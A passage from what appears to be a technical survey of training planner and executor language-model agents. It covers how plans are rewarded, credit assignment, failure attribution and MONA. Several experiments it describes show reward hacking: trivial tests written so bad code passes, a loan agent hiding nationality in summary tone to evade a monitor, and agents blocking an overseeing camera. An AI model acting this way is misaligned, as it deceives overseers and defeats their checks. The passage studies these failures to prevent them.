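The last term scores the solution, and the other two are the bonuses from section 1 that fade during training. The bonus for creating sub-agents counters what the developers call serial collapse. Suppose an untrained orchestrator scores 0.6 when it works alone and 0.4 when it delegates. Without a bonus, training would discourage delegation before the orchestrator had learned to do it well. A bonus of 0.3 raises the reward for delegating to 0.7, so the orchestrator keeps practising.

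The opposite failure is creating sub-agents that serve no purpose, which the developers call spurious parallelism. The term $r_{\text{finish}}$, the rate at which sub-agents complete their subtasks, discourages this but can favour trivial subtasks, because they are the easiest to finish.

The developers also limit the time a task takes, using a measure that doesn't charge for work done in parallel. Each stage costs the orchestrator's own steps plus those of its slowest sub-agent:

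$$\text{CriticalSteps}=\sum_{t}\Big(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}+\max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Big).$$

If the orchestrator takes 1 step and three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 31 steps, the orchestrator's 1 plus the longest sub-agent's 30. Splitting the longest subtask into two 15-step halves reduces the count to 16, while adding another sub-agent with an 8-step subtask doesn't change it. The training tasks include broad searches and long documents that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits, but the prompts never include an instruction to work in parallel.

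On broad searches, the system scored 79.0% on F1, which combines completeness and accuracy, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and ran up to 4.5 times faster. Its training used task scores rather than human preferences. The comparison shows the benefit of the whole system, but not how much of that benefit came from freezing the sub-agents.

Freezing also limits the orchestrator to what the sub-agents can already do. Switching to larger sub-agents partway through training eases this limit but changes the value of every plan at once. If people had labelled plans made for the small sub-agents, their preferences might favour smaller subtasks than the larger sub-agents need.

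### Training one part at a time

Qiao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Intelligence Agent*, train the two parts of a research agent in turn, so each learns while the other stays fixed. They first freeze the planner and train the executor to follow its search plans. They then freeze the executor and train the planner, which also continues to learn while the system is in use.

The planner's reward depends mainly on whether a language model judges the executor's answer correct by comparing it with a reference answer, and it uses no human preferences. A correct final answer adds 0.7, and a correct answer before any replanning adds 0.2. The remaining 0.1 is for choosing correctly whether to replan and for using the right format. The total can therefore reach 1.0 if the first plan succeeds, but only 0.8 if it needs correcting.

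The planner's reward rose more slowly than the executor's had. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to the indirect feedback a planner gets through its executor. Even so, after training, an 8-billion-parameter planner beat an untrained 32-billion-parameter one by an average of 2.4 points on tasks with images and 1.7 points on text-only tasks.

Training in stages can leave the executor out of date instead. It learns to follow the plans of an untrained planner and then has to carry out those of a trained one. Another round of executor training could fix that, but it would again change what happens when the planner sets a given subgoal.

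*WebAnchor* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses two stages, but a single model both plans and searches the web. In the first stage, the model writes a plan, and another language model scores it against a rubric that includes how well the plan divides up the task. This stage trains the model only on the text of the plan. In the second stage, the model carries out the task and gets a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matches the reference, and 0 otherwise.

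People influence the planner's reward through the rubric's criteria rather than through preference labels on its plans. A language model drafts the criteria from successful and failed runs, and people revise any that are unclear or mistaken. The rubric must agree closely with human judgements and rank a successful plan above an unsuccessful one at least 80% of the time.

That ranking test depends on the executor, because a run can fail even with a good plan. The criteria may therefore favour plans that suited the agents whose runs produced those criteria. Since both stages update the same parameters, the second stage can also change how the model plans after the rubric has stopped scoring its plans.

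The largest WebAnchor model answered 46.0% of questions correctly on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. The paper's text gives 42.0% for ordinary training on final answers, but its results table gives 44.0%, so the gain is either 2 or 4 points. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, the gain was only 0.6 points. The smaller models did slightly better on GAIA when the first stage rewarded correct answers instead of rubric scores. These results modestly support scoring the plan separately.

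### Training both together

*HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) trains the planner and executor together and restricts the planner to subgoals that the executor can probably achieve. The agent plays a version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The planner is a language model, and the executor is a much smaller neural network. Both learn from the game's rewards for completing goals, without human preferences.

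A separate model estimates the chance $C(o,g)$ that the executor will achieve goal $g$ from observation $o$. At each planner decision, the program offers each goal with probability

$$p_g=\max\{C(o,g),\,\epsilon\}.$$

A goal with an estimated success rate of 80% therefore appears in 80% of the planner's menus. The small minimum $\epsilon$ ensures that difficult goals still appear occasionally. Without it, the executor might never practise a goal it had failed at early on. In practice, a goal must also have enough recorded successes and executor training before it can appear.

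When the planner and executor complete a complex goal together, the program trains the executor on the whole run to achieve that goal directly. Later plans can then use a single subgoal where earlier ones needed several. Early in training, the planner called "go to tree" about ten times per attempt because the executor often failed at it. Later, it called "collect wood" directly. Someone who preferred the step-by-step plan early in training would have been right, but their label would have become misleading as the executor improved.

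In HERAKLES, Carta and colleagues limit the disruption by training the executor faster than the planner, so that it is more stable while the planner learns, and by training the planner on recent experience. After 250,000 time steps, HERAKLES had a Crafter score of 39.1 over five runs, compared with 27.6 for the best alternative. The score summarises success across 17 goals, with extra weight for difficult ones. However, an appendix reports a score of only about 15 for HERAKLES after the same amount of training, so the size of its lead is uncertain. The alternatives also learned faster at first, and a language model that chose basic actions without an executor succeeded in making a wooden pickaxe 75% of the time, compared with 47% for HERAKLES.

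### Replacing a frozen executor

Developers may upgrade a frozen executor after training the planner. Suppose they train a planner with an executor that succeeds at A 40% of the time, and the planner learns to choose B. They then deploy it with an executor that succeeds at A 80% of the time. Each choice of B now loses 1.7 points of expected value, but the loss is hard to notice because B still succeeds 90% of the time. The opposite change is easier to notice. If the planner learned to choose A with an executor that succeeded 80% of the time, and the new executor succeeded only 40% of the time, each choice of A would lose 2.3 points and failures would triple.

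Qiao and colleagues tested their method with other executors. Adding their planner and memory improved GPT-5.4's results by 8.9 points on LiveVQA, a set of questions about images, and by 6.4 points on the text-based HotpotQA. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained between 1.7 and 3.1 points. But the planner kept training with each new executor, and its memory filled with that executor's runs. The results show that a planner can adapt to a new executor, but not that its plans would suit one without further training.

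E³-Orch (section 1) provides more direct evidence because its orchestrator worked with executors that appeared only at test time. Training a planner on rewards averaged over several executors (section 6) may also make it less dependent on any one of them. Neither approach shows whether people would still prefer the same plans.

To find out, developers could keep the planner fixed, replace the executor, and ask people to compare the resulting outcomes with those from a planner retrained for the new executor. Refitting a success estimator like the one in HERAKLES would take less work and could stop the old planner from issuing subgoals that the replacement can't achieve. But it wouldn't make the planner switch from B to A, because B would still be available and the planner would still prefer it.

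## Crediting the plan for the result

The simplest way to reward a plan is to run it and see whether the task succeeds. However, a bad plan may earn a high reward because a strong executor completes the task anyway, and a good plan may earn a low one because a weak executor fails to carry it out.

Both errors make good and bad plans harder to tell apart. Suppose a strong executor succeeds 92% of the time with a good plan and 85% of the time with a bad one. That gap reaches twice its standard error after about 160 runs of each plan. A weak executor with success rates of 12% and 5% needs about 125. For an executor in between, with rates of 70% and 40%, 20 runs of each plan are enough. Freezing the executor, as the Kimi developers do, keeps these rates constant but doesn't widen the gaps.

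### Running the task with and without the plan

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, reward a plan for improving on what the executor can do alone. Their method, EAGLET, trains a language model to write a plan for the whole task, and the executor receives this plan with its instructions. The reward for a plan comes from four steps:

1. A weaker and a stronger executor, both frozen, each attempt the task once without the plan and once with it.
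2. For each executor, the program records 1 if the completion score was strictly higher with the plan, and 0 otherwise.
3. It multiplies that number by $(1+\alpha)^{n-m}$, where $n$ is the number of steps the executor took without the plan and $m$ is the number with it. Since $\alpha$ is 0.2, each step saved raises the reward by 20%.
4. It adds the results for the two executors, plus 1 if the plan has the required format.

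The weaker executor is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The stronger one is the same model, further trained on the tasks with a reinforcement learning method called GiGPO. Si and colleagues chose related models so that they would differ mainly in skill at the tasks. The completion scores come from the environment, with no human judgements.

Here is an example for one plan:

| Executor | Without the plan | With the plan | Reward |
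|---|---|---|---:|
| weaker | scores 0.4 in 20 steps | scores 0.9 in 16 steps | $1.2^4 = 2.07$ |
| stronger | scores 0.8 in 14 steps | scores 1.0 in 12 steps | $1.2^2 = 1.44$ |

The total is 3.51, or 4.51 with the point for format. The planner writes eight plans for each task, and training makes the plans with above-average rewards more likely.

This reduces the first error, because an executor that can succeed despite a bad plan can often complete the task without any plan, and the plan then gets no credit. The second error is still possible, because a good plan also gets no credit if the weaker executor can't follow it and the stronger one doesn't need it.

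### Which improvements count

Suppose the stronger executor in the example had scored 1.0 in 14 steps without a plan. A plan that cut this to 7 steps would get no reward from that executor, because the score can't rise above 1.0. Si and colleagues write that when two runs have the same completion rate, the plan for the shorter run gets more reward. Under their formula, that is true only if both plans beat the run without a plan.

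A harmful plan gets a reward of 0, the same as a plan that changes nothing. Subtracting the score without the plan from the score with it would instead give −1 to a plan that turned a success into a failure. Before this stage, the planner learns from examples written by another language model, and a filter removes any example that lowers either executor's score.

When a task can only succeed or fail, the run without a plan mostly determines which tasks count. If the executor succeeds without a plan, all eight plans get a reward of 0. If it fails without one, a plan earns a reward whenever the executor succeeds with it, as it would if the reward were task success. This assumes that the program compares all eight plans with the same unaided run. If it repeats that run for each plan, luck matters more, and a useless plan would earn a reward in a quarter of cases when the executor succeeds half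 the time.

The step factor can also affect the reward more than success does. If two plans both turn a failure into a success and one finishes four steps sooner, the faster plan earns 2.07 times the reward of the slower one. That difference is larger than the difference in reward between the slower plan and a plan that fails. A thorough plan can lose almost all of its reward. If the executor gives up after 5 steps without the plan but completes the task in 25 with it, the reward is multiplied by $1.2^{-20}$, or about 0.03.

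In the experiments, the step factor had a small effect. On household tasks, it saved about one step per task and raised the average score from 83.2 to 84.0.

### Results with other executors

Si and colleagues tested EAGLET on ScienceWorld, a set of science experiments described in text, ALFWorld, which has household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They compared it with an earlier planner from Xiong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*. The scores are average task rewards on a scale of 0 to 100:

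| Executor | No plan | With MPO | With EAGLET |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 55.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 79.4 | 82.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained with GiGPO | 82.8 | 84.2 | 87.6 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 88.1 |

EAGLET's planner trained only with the two Llama executors, so the GPT results show that its plans also helped executors it had not trained with. As with E³-Orch in section 5, the test measured only task success. GPT-5 also needed fewer steps with EAGLET, averaging 9.4 instead of 11.4 on ScienceWorld and ALFWorld.

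A further experiment changed only the planner's training reward, with GPT-4.1 as the executor on ALFWorld:

| Training reward | Average score |
|---|---:|
| none (the planner only imitates examples) | 79.6 |
| completion score of the weaker executor | 81.5 |
| improvement of the weaker executor | 82.7 |
| improvement of the stronger executor | 80.0 |
| improvement of both | 84.0 |
| improvement of two executors from different model families | 82.5 |

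Running the plans and rewarding the completion score added 1.9 points over imitation. Comparing with the unaided run and counting steps added another 1.2, and the second executor added 1.3 more. These differences are small, since 1.3 points is fewer than four of the 274 test tasks.

Rewards from the stronger executor alone were a poor measure of plan quality. Si and colleagues say this was because the rewards were sparse and because the executor could complete a task despite a bad plan, which would then be rewarded highly. The first explanation is more convincing, because an executor that could complete a task with a bad plan would usually have completed it with no plan, and the bad plan would then have received no reward.

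### Turning repeated runs into preferences

MPO's planner also writes five plans per task, but a single frozen executor tries each plan five times. The plan's average completion score estimates its value $V$ from section 1. DPO then uses the plan with the highest average as the preferred plan and the one with the lowest as the rejected plan. MPO skips tasks on which all five plans tie.

Xiong and colleagues decided against a reward model trained on human preferences because they considered labels expensive and argued that a labeller's preferences between plans might not match what works for the agent. MPO's labels come from running the plans, which avoids that mismatch and makes them an automatic form of current-execution feedback. People only checked and corrected the example plans that the planner first learned to imitate.

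The runs added information that the checked examples lacked. Qwen2.5-7B's score on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks fell from 75.4 to 73.9 when it carried out plans from a planner trained only on the examples. With plans from the planner after DPO, the score rose to 82.8.

Averaging scores before comparing plans also corrects the error from section 2, where most comparisons of single runs ranked plan A higher even though B was worth slightly more. If A succeeds 60% of the time and the scores are exact, B has the higher average 52% of the time with five runs and 71% of the time with 100.

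Five runs per plan are still very few. If all five plans for a task truly succeeded half the time, they would all tie on only 0.6% of tasks. On the rest, the preferred and rejected plans would be picked by chance. Across all tasks, the best plan would appear to succeed 50 percentage points more often than the worst, on average. These chance labels don't favour any particular kind of plan, but they dilute the informative ones.

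In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning*, Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) run each of 10 plans 50 times. For a plan that succeeds half the time, this gives a standard error of 7 percentage points, compared with 22 for 5 runs. They also train the executor to follow the plans in a game world, then use its success rates to create new preference pairs for the planner.

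After two rounds, the executor succeeded at 45% of simple instructions, compared with 39% without DPO. On new combinations of goals, it succeeded 17% of the time, against 11% for an executor trained for as long with a fixed planner. All of these labels were automatic.

Volovikova and colleagues describe DPO as a mild bias towards plans the executor can learn early, rather than precise credit assignment. DPO could therefore disfavour a slower-to-learn plan before the executor has mastered it. They also acknowledge that when training stalls, it is unclear whether the plans or the executor is the cause.

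### Separate credit within one run

*HiPER* divides the credit for a single run between subgoals and actions. At each turn, one language model keeps or replaces the current subgoal and then chooses an action. Training uses advantages, which estimate how much better a decision turned out than the agent's average from the same point.

The method learns two predictions of the task reward still to come. Call them $V^{\text{plan}}(s)$, for when the agent is about to choose a subgoal in state $s$, and $V^{\text{act}}(s,g)$, for when it is already pursuing subgoal $g$. If the agent collects reward $r$ while pursuing $g$ and chooses its next subgoal in state $s'$, the advantages are

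$$A^{\text{plan}} = r + V^{\text{plan}}(s') - V^{\text{plan}}(s),$$

$$A^{\text{act}} = r + V^{\text{plan}}(s') - V^{\text{act}}(s,g).$$

These formulas leave out discounting and the later subgoals that the full planning estimate includes. The second formula gives the advantage of the first action under a subgoal, and each later action has its own advantage.

Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of success before it chooses a subgoal and a 70% chance once it has chosen a good one. It then carries out the subgoal badly, which lowers the chance to 60%. With no reward along the way, the planning advantage is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and the action advantage is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. Training therefore makes the subgoal more likely and the actions less likely. A method that used only the final result would make both more likely or both less likely.

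The separation isn't complete, because the planning advantage includes the loss from poor execution. The subgoal was worth 0.2 but received only 0.1. If the predictions are accurate, gains and losses from execution average out over many runs, so the average credit reflects the subgoal's value with the current executor. A designer could instead credit the subgoal with $V^{\text{act}}(s,g)-V^{\text{plan}}(s)$, which is 0.2 here, but any error in the predictions would then directly affect the planner's reward.

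The decision whether to switch subgoals has its own advantage. Suppose the agent has a 40% chance of success if it continues and 60% if it switches, and it switches a quarter of the time. The advantage is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 for switching and −0.25 × 0.2 = −0.05 for continuing.

On ALFWorld, *HiPER* reports success rates of 97.4% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 95.3% with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, averaged over three seeds. GiGPO, the best earlier method, reached 90.8% and 86.7% with models of the same sizes. Training used the task's own reward, with no labels on subgoals.

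Part of the gain came just from asking the model to write down subgoals. With the smaller model, PPO, the standard algorithm that *HiPER* builds on, reached 68.2% with ordinary prompts and 81.3% with *HiPER*'s prompts. *HiPER* scored another 14 points higher, which is the best measure of what separate credit added. Its lead over GiGPO with the same prompts was 4.2 points.

### Rewarding part of the process

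Another way to separate planning from execution is to score each one directly. *PilotRL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first trains a model to follow plans written by DeepSeek-V3, another language model. DeepSeek-V3 also scores each action 2 if it fully follows the current step of the plan, 1 if it partly does, and 0 if it doesn't. This should make later results more informative, because a failure is better evidence about the plan when the executor is known to have followed it.

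Rewarding obedience has a drawback when the plan is wrong. The reward also includes a score for the result, which the program puts on the same scale as the score for obedience. If both run from 0 to 1, an executor that follows a bad plan and fails gets 1 for obedience and 0 for the result. One that ignores the plan and completes the task efficiently gets 0 for obedience and 1 for the result, so neither behaviour has an advantage.

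The second stage trains the same model to write plans. DeepSeek-V3 rates each plan for correctness, format and how well the executor can follow it, so a weak executor can still lower the score of a good plan. The final stage rewards only the result and the format of the output.

Across three base models, PilotRL's average scores were between 68.5 and 70.4, compared with 63.3 to 67.0 for training on results and format alone. But DeepSeek-V3 simulated the environment and judged both the training runs and the test results, so some of the gain could come from learning what DeepSeek-V3 rewards.

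Lu and colleagues also found that separate planner and executor models scored 5.6% lower than one model in both roles. The separate models didn't go through the final stage of joint training, so the comparison doesn't show whether sharing a model caused the difference.

Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, apply the idea to agents that search the web and run code. In their method, RLTR, the model they call the planner makes the tool calls itself, and a second model writes the answer from the results. This differs from the split between planner and executor in earlier sections, but the credit problem is similar because a thorough search can still lead to a badly written answer.

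RLTR therefore ignores the answer during training. A language model judges several times whether the tool calls were complete. The reward is the average of these judgments, with penalties for repeated or faulty calls. On difficult questions with known answers, an 8-billion-parameter agent trained this way got 51.6% right, compared with 45.2% when the reward depended on the final answer. The model that wrote the answers had no extra training.

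Li and colleagues checked the reward against human labels on 925 runs. Judgements of complete tool use agreed with people 74.59% of the time, and judgements of the final answer agreed 65.30% of the time. This appears to favour the process reward, but the paper's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, suggest a problem. If they treat correct runs as the positive class, the approximate counts are:

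| Judgement | Correct runs accepted | Incorrect runs rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| complete tool use | 648 | 42 |
| final answer | 513 | 91 |

People must then have marked between 70% and 90% of the runs as correct. A judge that approved every run would agree with them 70% to 90% of the time, so 74.59% agreement may be no better than that. The process judge did better because it accepted more good runs, although the answer judge rejected about twice as many bad ones.

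### Finding the step that caused a failure

If a program could read the record of a failed run and identify the mistake responsible, it could penalise the planner only for failures the plan caused. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a program could identify the mistake, using 184 failures from 127 multi-agent language-model systems. Three experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure.

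A mistake counts as decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later actions so they are also correct, would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes meet this test, the earliest is the decisive one.

Under this definition, planners tend to get the blame because they act first. Suppose a plan has a small flaw that a competent executor could work around, but the executor then deletes the file it needs. Correcting either mistake would save the task if everything afterwards went perfectly, so the blame goes to the plan, which came first. The assumption, as in idealized-execution feedback, is that everything after the plan goes well. A developer would have to correct the plan and let the real executor try again several times to learn what the plan contributed with that executor.

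Experts took 84 hours in total to label the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels. The best accuracy for automatic methods was 53.5% in identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% in identifying the exact step. On the longer records from a hand-built system, the best accuracy for the step was 8.77%. Zhang and colleagues used models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, so current models may do better.

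This level of accuracy would add little to a planner's training. Suppose the plan causes 30% of failures in a two-part agent, and the program identifies the responsible part 53.5% of the time, regardless of which part it is. A failure that the program attributes to the plan would then have a 33% chance of being caused by the plan, barely above the 30% chance for any failure.

Later work has tried several ways to improve attribution. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) uses a technique from software testing to look for actions that are more common in failed runs than in successful ones. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses causal inference to trace errors that spread from one agent to another.

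*StepFinder* (2026) trains a model on artificial failures. A language model writes each failed run together with its cause, so experts don't have to label it. But artificial errors may be easier to find than real ones, so results on Zhang and colleagues' human-labelled failures matter more than results on artificial ones.

A newer benchmark, *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), collects several expert views of each failure, because more than one explanation may be reasonable. A planner's reward could reflect this by dividing the blame when experts disagree.

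Zhang and colleagues and a later benchmark, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), also report a looser accuracy measure, which counts a prediction as correct if it is within a set number of steps of the labelled one. This makes sense for debugging but not for dividing credit. If the planner gives a bad instruction at step 6 and the executor acts on it at step 7, a prediction of step 7 is only one step out but attributes the error to the executor instead of the planner.

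### When people's preferences supply the score

EAGLET, MPO and *HiPER* rely on an environment that can score the task. For a research report or a tidy room, the score might instead come from a reward model fitted to people's preferences between outcomes. Write $R_1$ and $R_0$ for the true quality of the result with and without the plan, $b_1$ and $b_0$ for the reward model's systematic errors, and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_0$ for its random ones. The measured improvement is

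$$(R_1-R_0)+(b_1-b_0)+(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_0).$$

If the random errors in the two scores each have variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is $\rho$, the variance of their difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. Compared with a single score, subtraction therefore doubles the noise variance when the errors are independent and reduces it only when $\rho$ is above one half.

Noisy scores almost never tie exactly, so under EAGLET's strict inequality, a plan that changes nothing would earn a reward about half the time. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, a plan that improves the result by 0.1 would earn a reward 76% of the time, and one that worsens it by 0.1 would earn a reward 24% of the time.

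The step factor makes this worse. If the harmful plan also saves 10 steps, each of its rewards is multiplied by 6.2, which raises their average to about 1.5. The helpful plan averages 0.76 if it saves no steps. Training would then favour plans that make the executor stop early.

Requiring an improvement of more than 0.2 would reject 92% of plans that change nothing, but also 76% of plans with a true improvement of 0.1. Averaging four runs with the plan and four without works better if the errors are independent between runs. The runs with a plan whose true improvement is 0.1 would then have the higher average 92% of the time.

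Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, but the subtraction cancels those that affect both scores equally, including the arbitrary constant that comparisons leave in a reward model's scores. If the reward model overrates both results by 0.3, the measured improvement is still correct. But if it overrates only long reports by 0.3, a plan whose only effect is to make a short report long will appear to improve the report by 0.3, however many times the executor repeats the task. The planner then learns to write plans that produce longer reports.

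MPO would have a similar problem, because choosing the highest-scoring of five plans favours plans whose results the reward model overrates. In *HiPER*, the learned predictions would cancel out any of the reward model's errors that were the same for every run from a given state, but both the subgoals and the actions would still get credit for exploiting the remaining errors.

One way to catch these errors is to show people pairs of results from the same executor, one with the plan and one without, without telling them which is which. If they see no difference where the reward model scores the result with the plan much higher, the planner is probably exploiting an error. Their preference labels could then help retrain the reward model.

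## Approving the plan in advance or scoring the result afterwards

EAGLET and MPO (section 6) run a plan before scoring it. The alternative is to have a judge approve the plan before the executor acts. Training on advance approval teaches the planner to write plans that look good to the judge, while training on results teaches it to write whatever leads to a high score, even if the plan works by exploiting a flaw in the executor or the reward model.

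Suppose a planner can choose among three plans:

| Plan | True value | Judge's score in advance | Score of the result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| sound | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| persuasive but flawed | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| exploits the scoring | 1 | 2 | 9 |

Advance approval selects the flawed plan, which loses 3 points compared with the sound one, and outcome scoring selects the exploit, which loses 5. Adding the two scores happens to select the sound plan, by 12 to 11, but the exploit would win with 13 if it looked harmless enough to score 4 in advance.

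### Keeping later rewards out of earlier decisions

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses hacks that need at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, a coding agent might write tests that are too easy, then write bad code that passes them.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ to maximise the immediate reward plus everything that follows:

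$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big].$$

MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, replaces the sum with a judge's approval:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the judge's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The judge makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that make sense to the judge.

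Suppose an agent earns 0.1 for writing a correct set of tests, plus the fraction of those tests that its code then passes. Its code passes 60% of a varied set and all of a trivial set, and both sets are correct. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 0.7 for the varied set and 1.1 for the trivial set, so it pushes the agent towards trivial tests. MONA credits that step with 0.1 for either set. This removes the reason to write trivial tests, but the agent has a reason to write varied ones only if the judge also rewards coverage.

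Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this using a diagram of which variables affect which rewards. MONA training gives the agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards through its actions, but it does leave an incentive to influence the current approval, for instance by misleading the judge. The agent may also hack the reward by accident, or because of habits it learned elsewhere.

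### Three tests with automatic approval

In the coding experiment, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, and another language model checked whether the agent's tests were valid and correct but ignored their coverage. The researchers trained each method with ten random seeds. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent typically repeated one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned the input unchanged. This agent earned a higher measured reward than the MONA agent but did worse on a separate set of good tests.

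In the second test, the agent summarised each loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 point and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.4.

With ordinary training, the agent scored above that limit. It learned to describe English applicants more negatively, then used the tone of the summary to decide. A monitor that penalised references to nationality barely detected this, with an average penalty that stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The MONA agent scored close to the limit, and changing an applicant's stated nationality didn't affect its results.

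In the third test, an agent on a small grid had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. By blocking the camera with one box, the agent could push both boxes into the hole and earn 2 points instead of 1. A MONA agent didn't learn to do this, but agents that optimised over more steps did. Training with MONA also stopped an agent that initially always blocked the camera from doing so.

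None of the approval in these experiments came from people. The two language-model tests mainly show the effect of removing later rewards, because their approval signals were very limited. In one loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, and the results were much the same. The grid test is more informative about foresight, because its approval came from a policy that did the task properly.

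### How a frozen executor can bring the problem back

Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on results. In the loan task, they gave the agent's summary to a frozen decision-making model and rewarded the summary according to the model's decision. Reward hacking returned because the agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, which swayed the model.

This is similar to training a planner with a frozen executor, though the paper doesn't describe it that way. The summary corresponds to the plan, and the decision-maker to the executor. If the comparison holds, freezing the executor prevents non-stationarity (section 5) but still lets the planner exploit the executor's habits. Those habits may even be easier to exploit because they stay the same throughout training. EAGLET and MPO both reward plans by running frozen executors, so they could have this problem on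 any task where a bad result can get a good score.

Freezing the executor might still limit the damage by preventing it from learning to read a code that develops during training. When the same agent wrote the summaries and made the decisions, ordinary training at first led it to use cues that an untrained decision-maker would also respond to. Later, the agent developed a code that it could read better than the untrained model could.

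### Applying MONA to a planner

Farquhar and colleagues don't test an agent with a separate planner and executor, so we can only infer how MONA would apply to one. If the planner writes the whole plan at once, it makes only one decision. MONA would then base the planner's reward on the judge's approval of the plan and leave out the result.

If the planner issues subgoals one at a time, each subgoal would earn its own approval under MONA. Suppose a cleaning robot's planner can set the subgoal of turning the room's camera to the wall, after which every later subgoal gets full marks. Ordinary training would credit those marks to turning the camera. With MONA, turning the camera earns only its own approval, which should be low because the judge sees no use for it.

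The judge could still look at the results of earlier subgoals before approving the next one, because those results are part of the current state. But the new approval mustn't count towards the earlier decisions.

The executor would need separate protection. A subgoal that takes the executor 50 steps is a single step for the planner, and the executor could use a multi-step hack to appear to have reached the subgoal. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps no larger than the judge can evaluate accurately, which would favour smaller subgoals.

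They also rank sources of approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The planner versions in the right-hand column are inferred:

| Source of approval | Version for a planner |
|---|---|
| The judge predicts whether the action would help if they finished the task themselves | Would this plan work if I carried it out? |
| The judge predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Current-execution feedback |
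| The judge relies on a more capable predictor, such as a prediction market | An expert forecast of whether the plan will succeed |
| The judge finishes the task in a simulator | A person carries out the plan in simulation |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | A simulated executor carries out the plan |
| The agent finishes the task for real | Ordinary outcome scoring |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases. A planner's judge would still need to know how reliable the executor is (section 2).

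### What the judge fails to foresee

MONA can find the best policy if the judge's approval perfectly reflects how well an optimal agent could do after each action. If it reflects how well a particular expert would do, the trained agent should do at least as well as that expert. Both are mathematical results that assume perfect optimization.

A good action gets little reward if the judge can't see why it is good. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players until the game was over. Farquhar and colleagues say it would be difficult, if not impossible, for an agent trained with MONA to learn such a move.

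For example, if the judge doesn't know that plan A's success rate has risen from 40% to 80%, the planner keeps choosing plan B and loses 1.7 points each time (section 5). With outcome scoring, the gap would reach twice its standard error after about 28 runs of each plan. With MONA, the planner's reward would never reveal the mistake, so someone would have to measure A's success rate again and tell the judge.

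Foresight also mattered in the grid test. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent that looked one step ahead did the task properly less often. Letting it optimise over a few more steps helped, but too many steps led it to block the camera. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

Designers can't count on a longer horizon to improve performance, either. In an example from the paper, an agent looking one step ahead earns 91 and one looking two steps ahead earns −91. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and proposed it for much more capable ones.

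### Whether people can tell good plans from bad ones

*Plan-Then-Execute* provides evidence on advance approval from a study with 248 participants, six everyday tasks and an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three were flawed. Participants said whether they trusted that executing the plan would give the correct outcome.

The table covers the 63 participants who could neither edit the plan nor intervene in its execution:

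| Task | Expert rating of the plan, out of 5 | Participants who trusted the plan | Correct executions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| book a TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| plan a trip | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, participants trusted 86% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones. A planner rewarded for this kind of yes-or-no approval would learn almost nothing about which plans were flawed. People might do better when comparing two plans, but the study didn't test that.

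The experts' ratings weren't a reliable guide to results either. The trip plan was correct, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. On the credit card task, the agent usually succeeded despite a flawed plan. Even a judge who agreed with the experts on every plan would have given misleading feedback about how the current agent would carry out these two tasks.

If the participants' trust in a plan was unrelated to luck in its execution, about 53% of their advance judgements were right. After seeing the execution, the same participants judged its correctness accurately 66% of the time. Seeing the result seems to have helped, but on the trip task they were still right only 37% of the time.

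Letting people edit the plans lowered average plan quality from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. Editing improved the currency plan but made all three correct plans worse. On the trip task, intervening during execution was more useful, raising the success rate from 6% to 23% among people who hadn't edited the plan. This makes sense because the mistake appeared only during execution.

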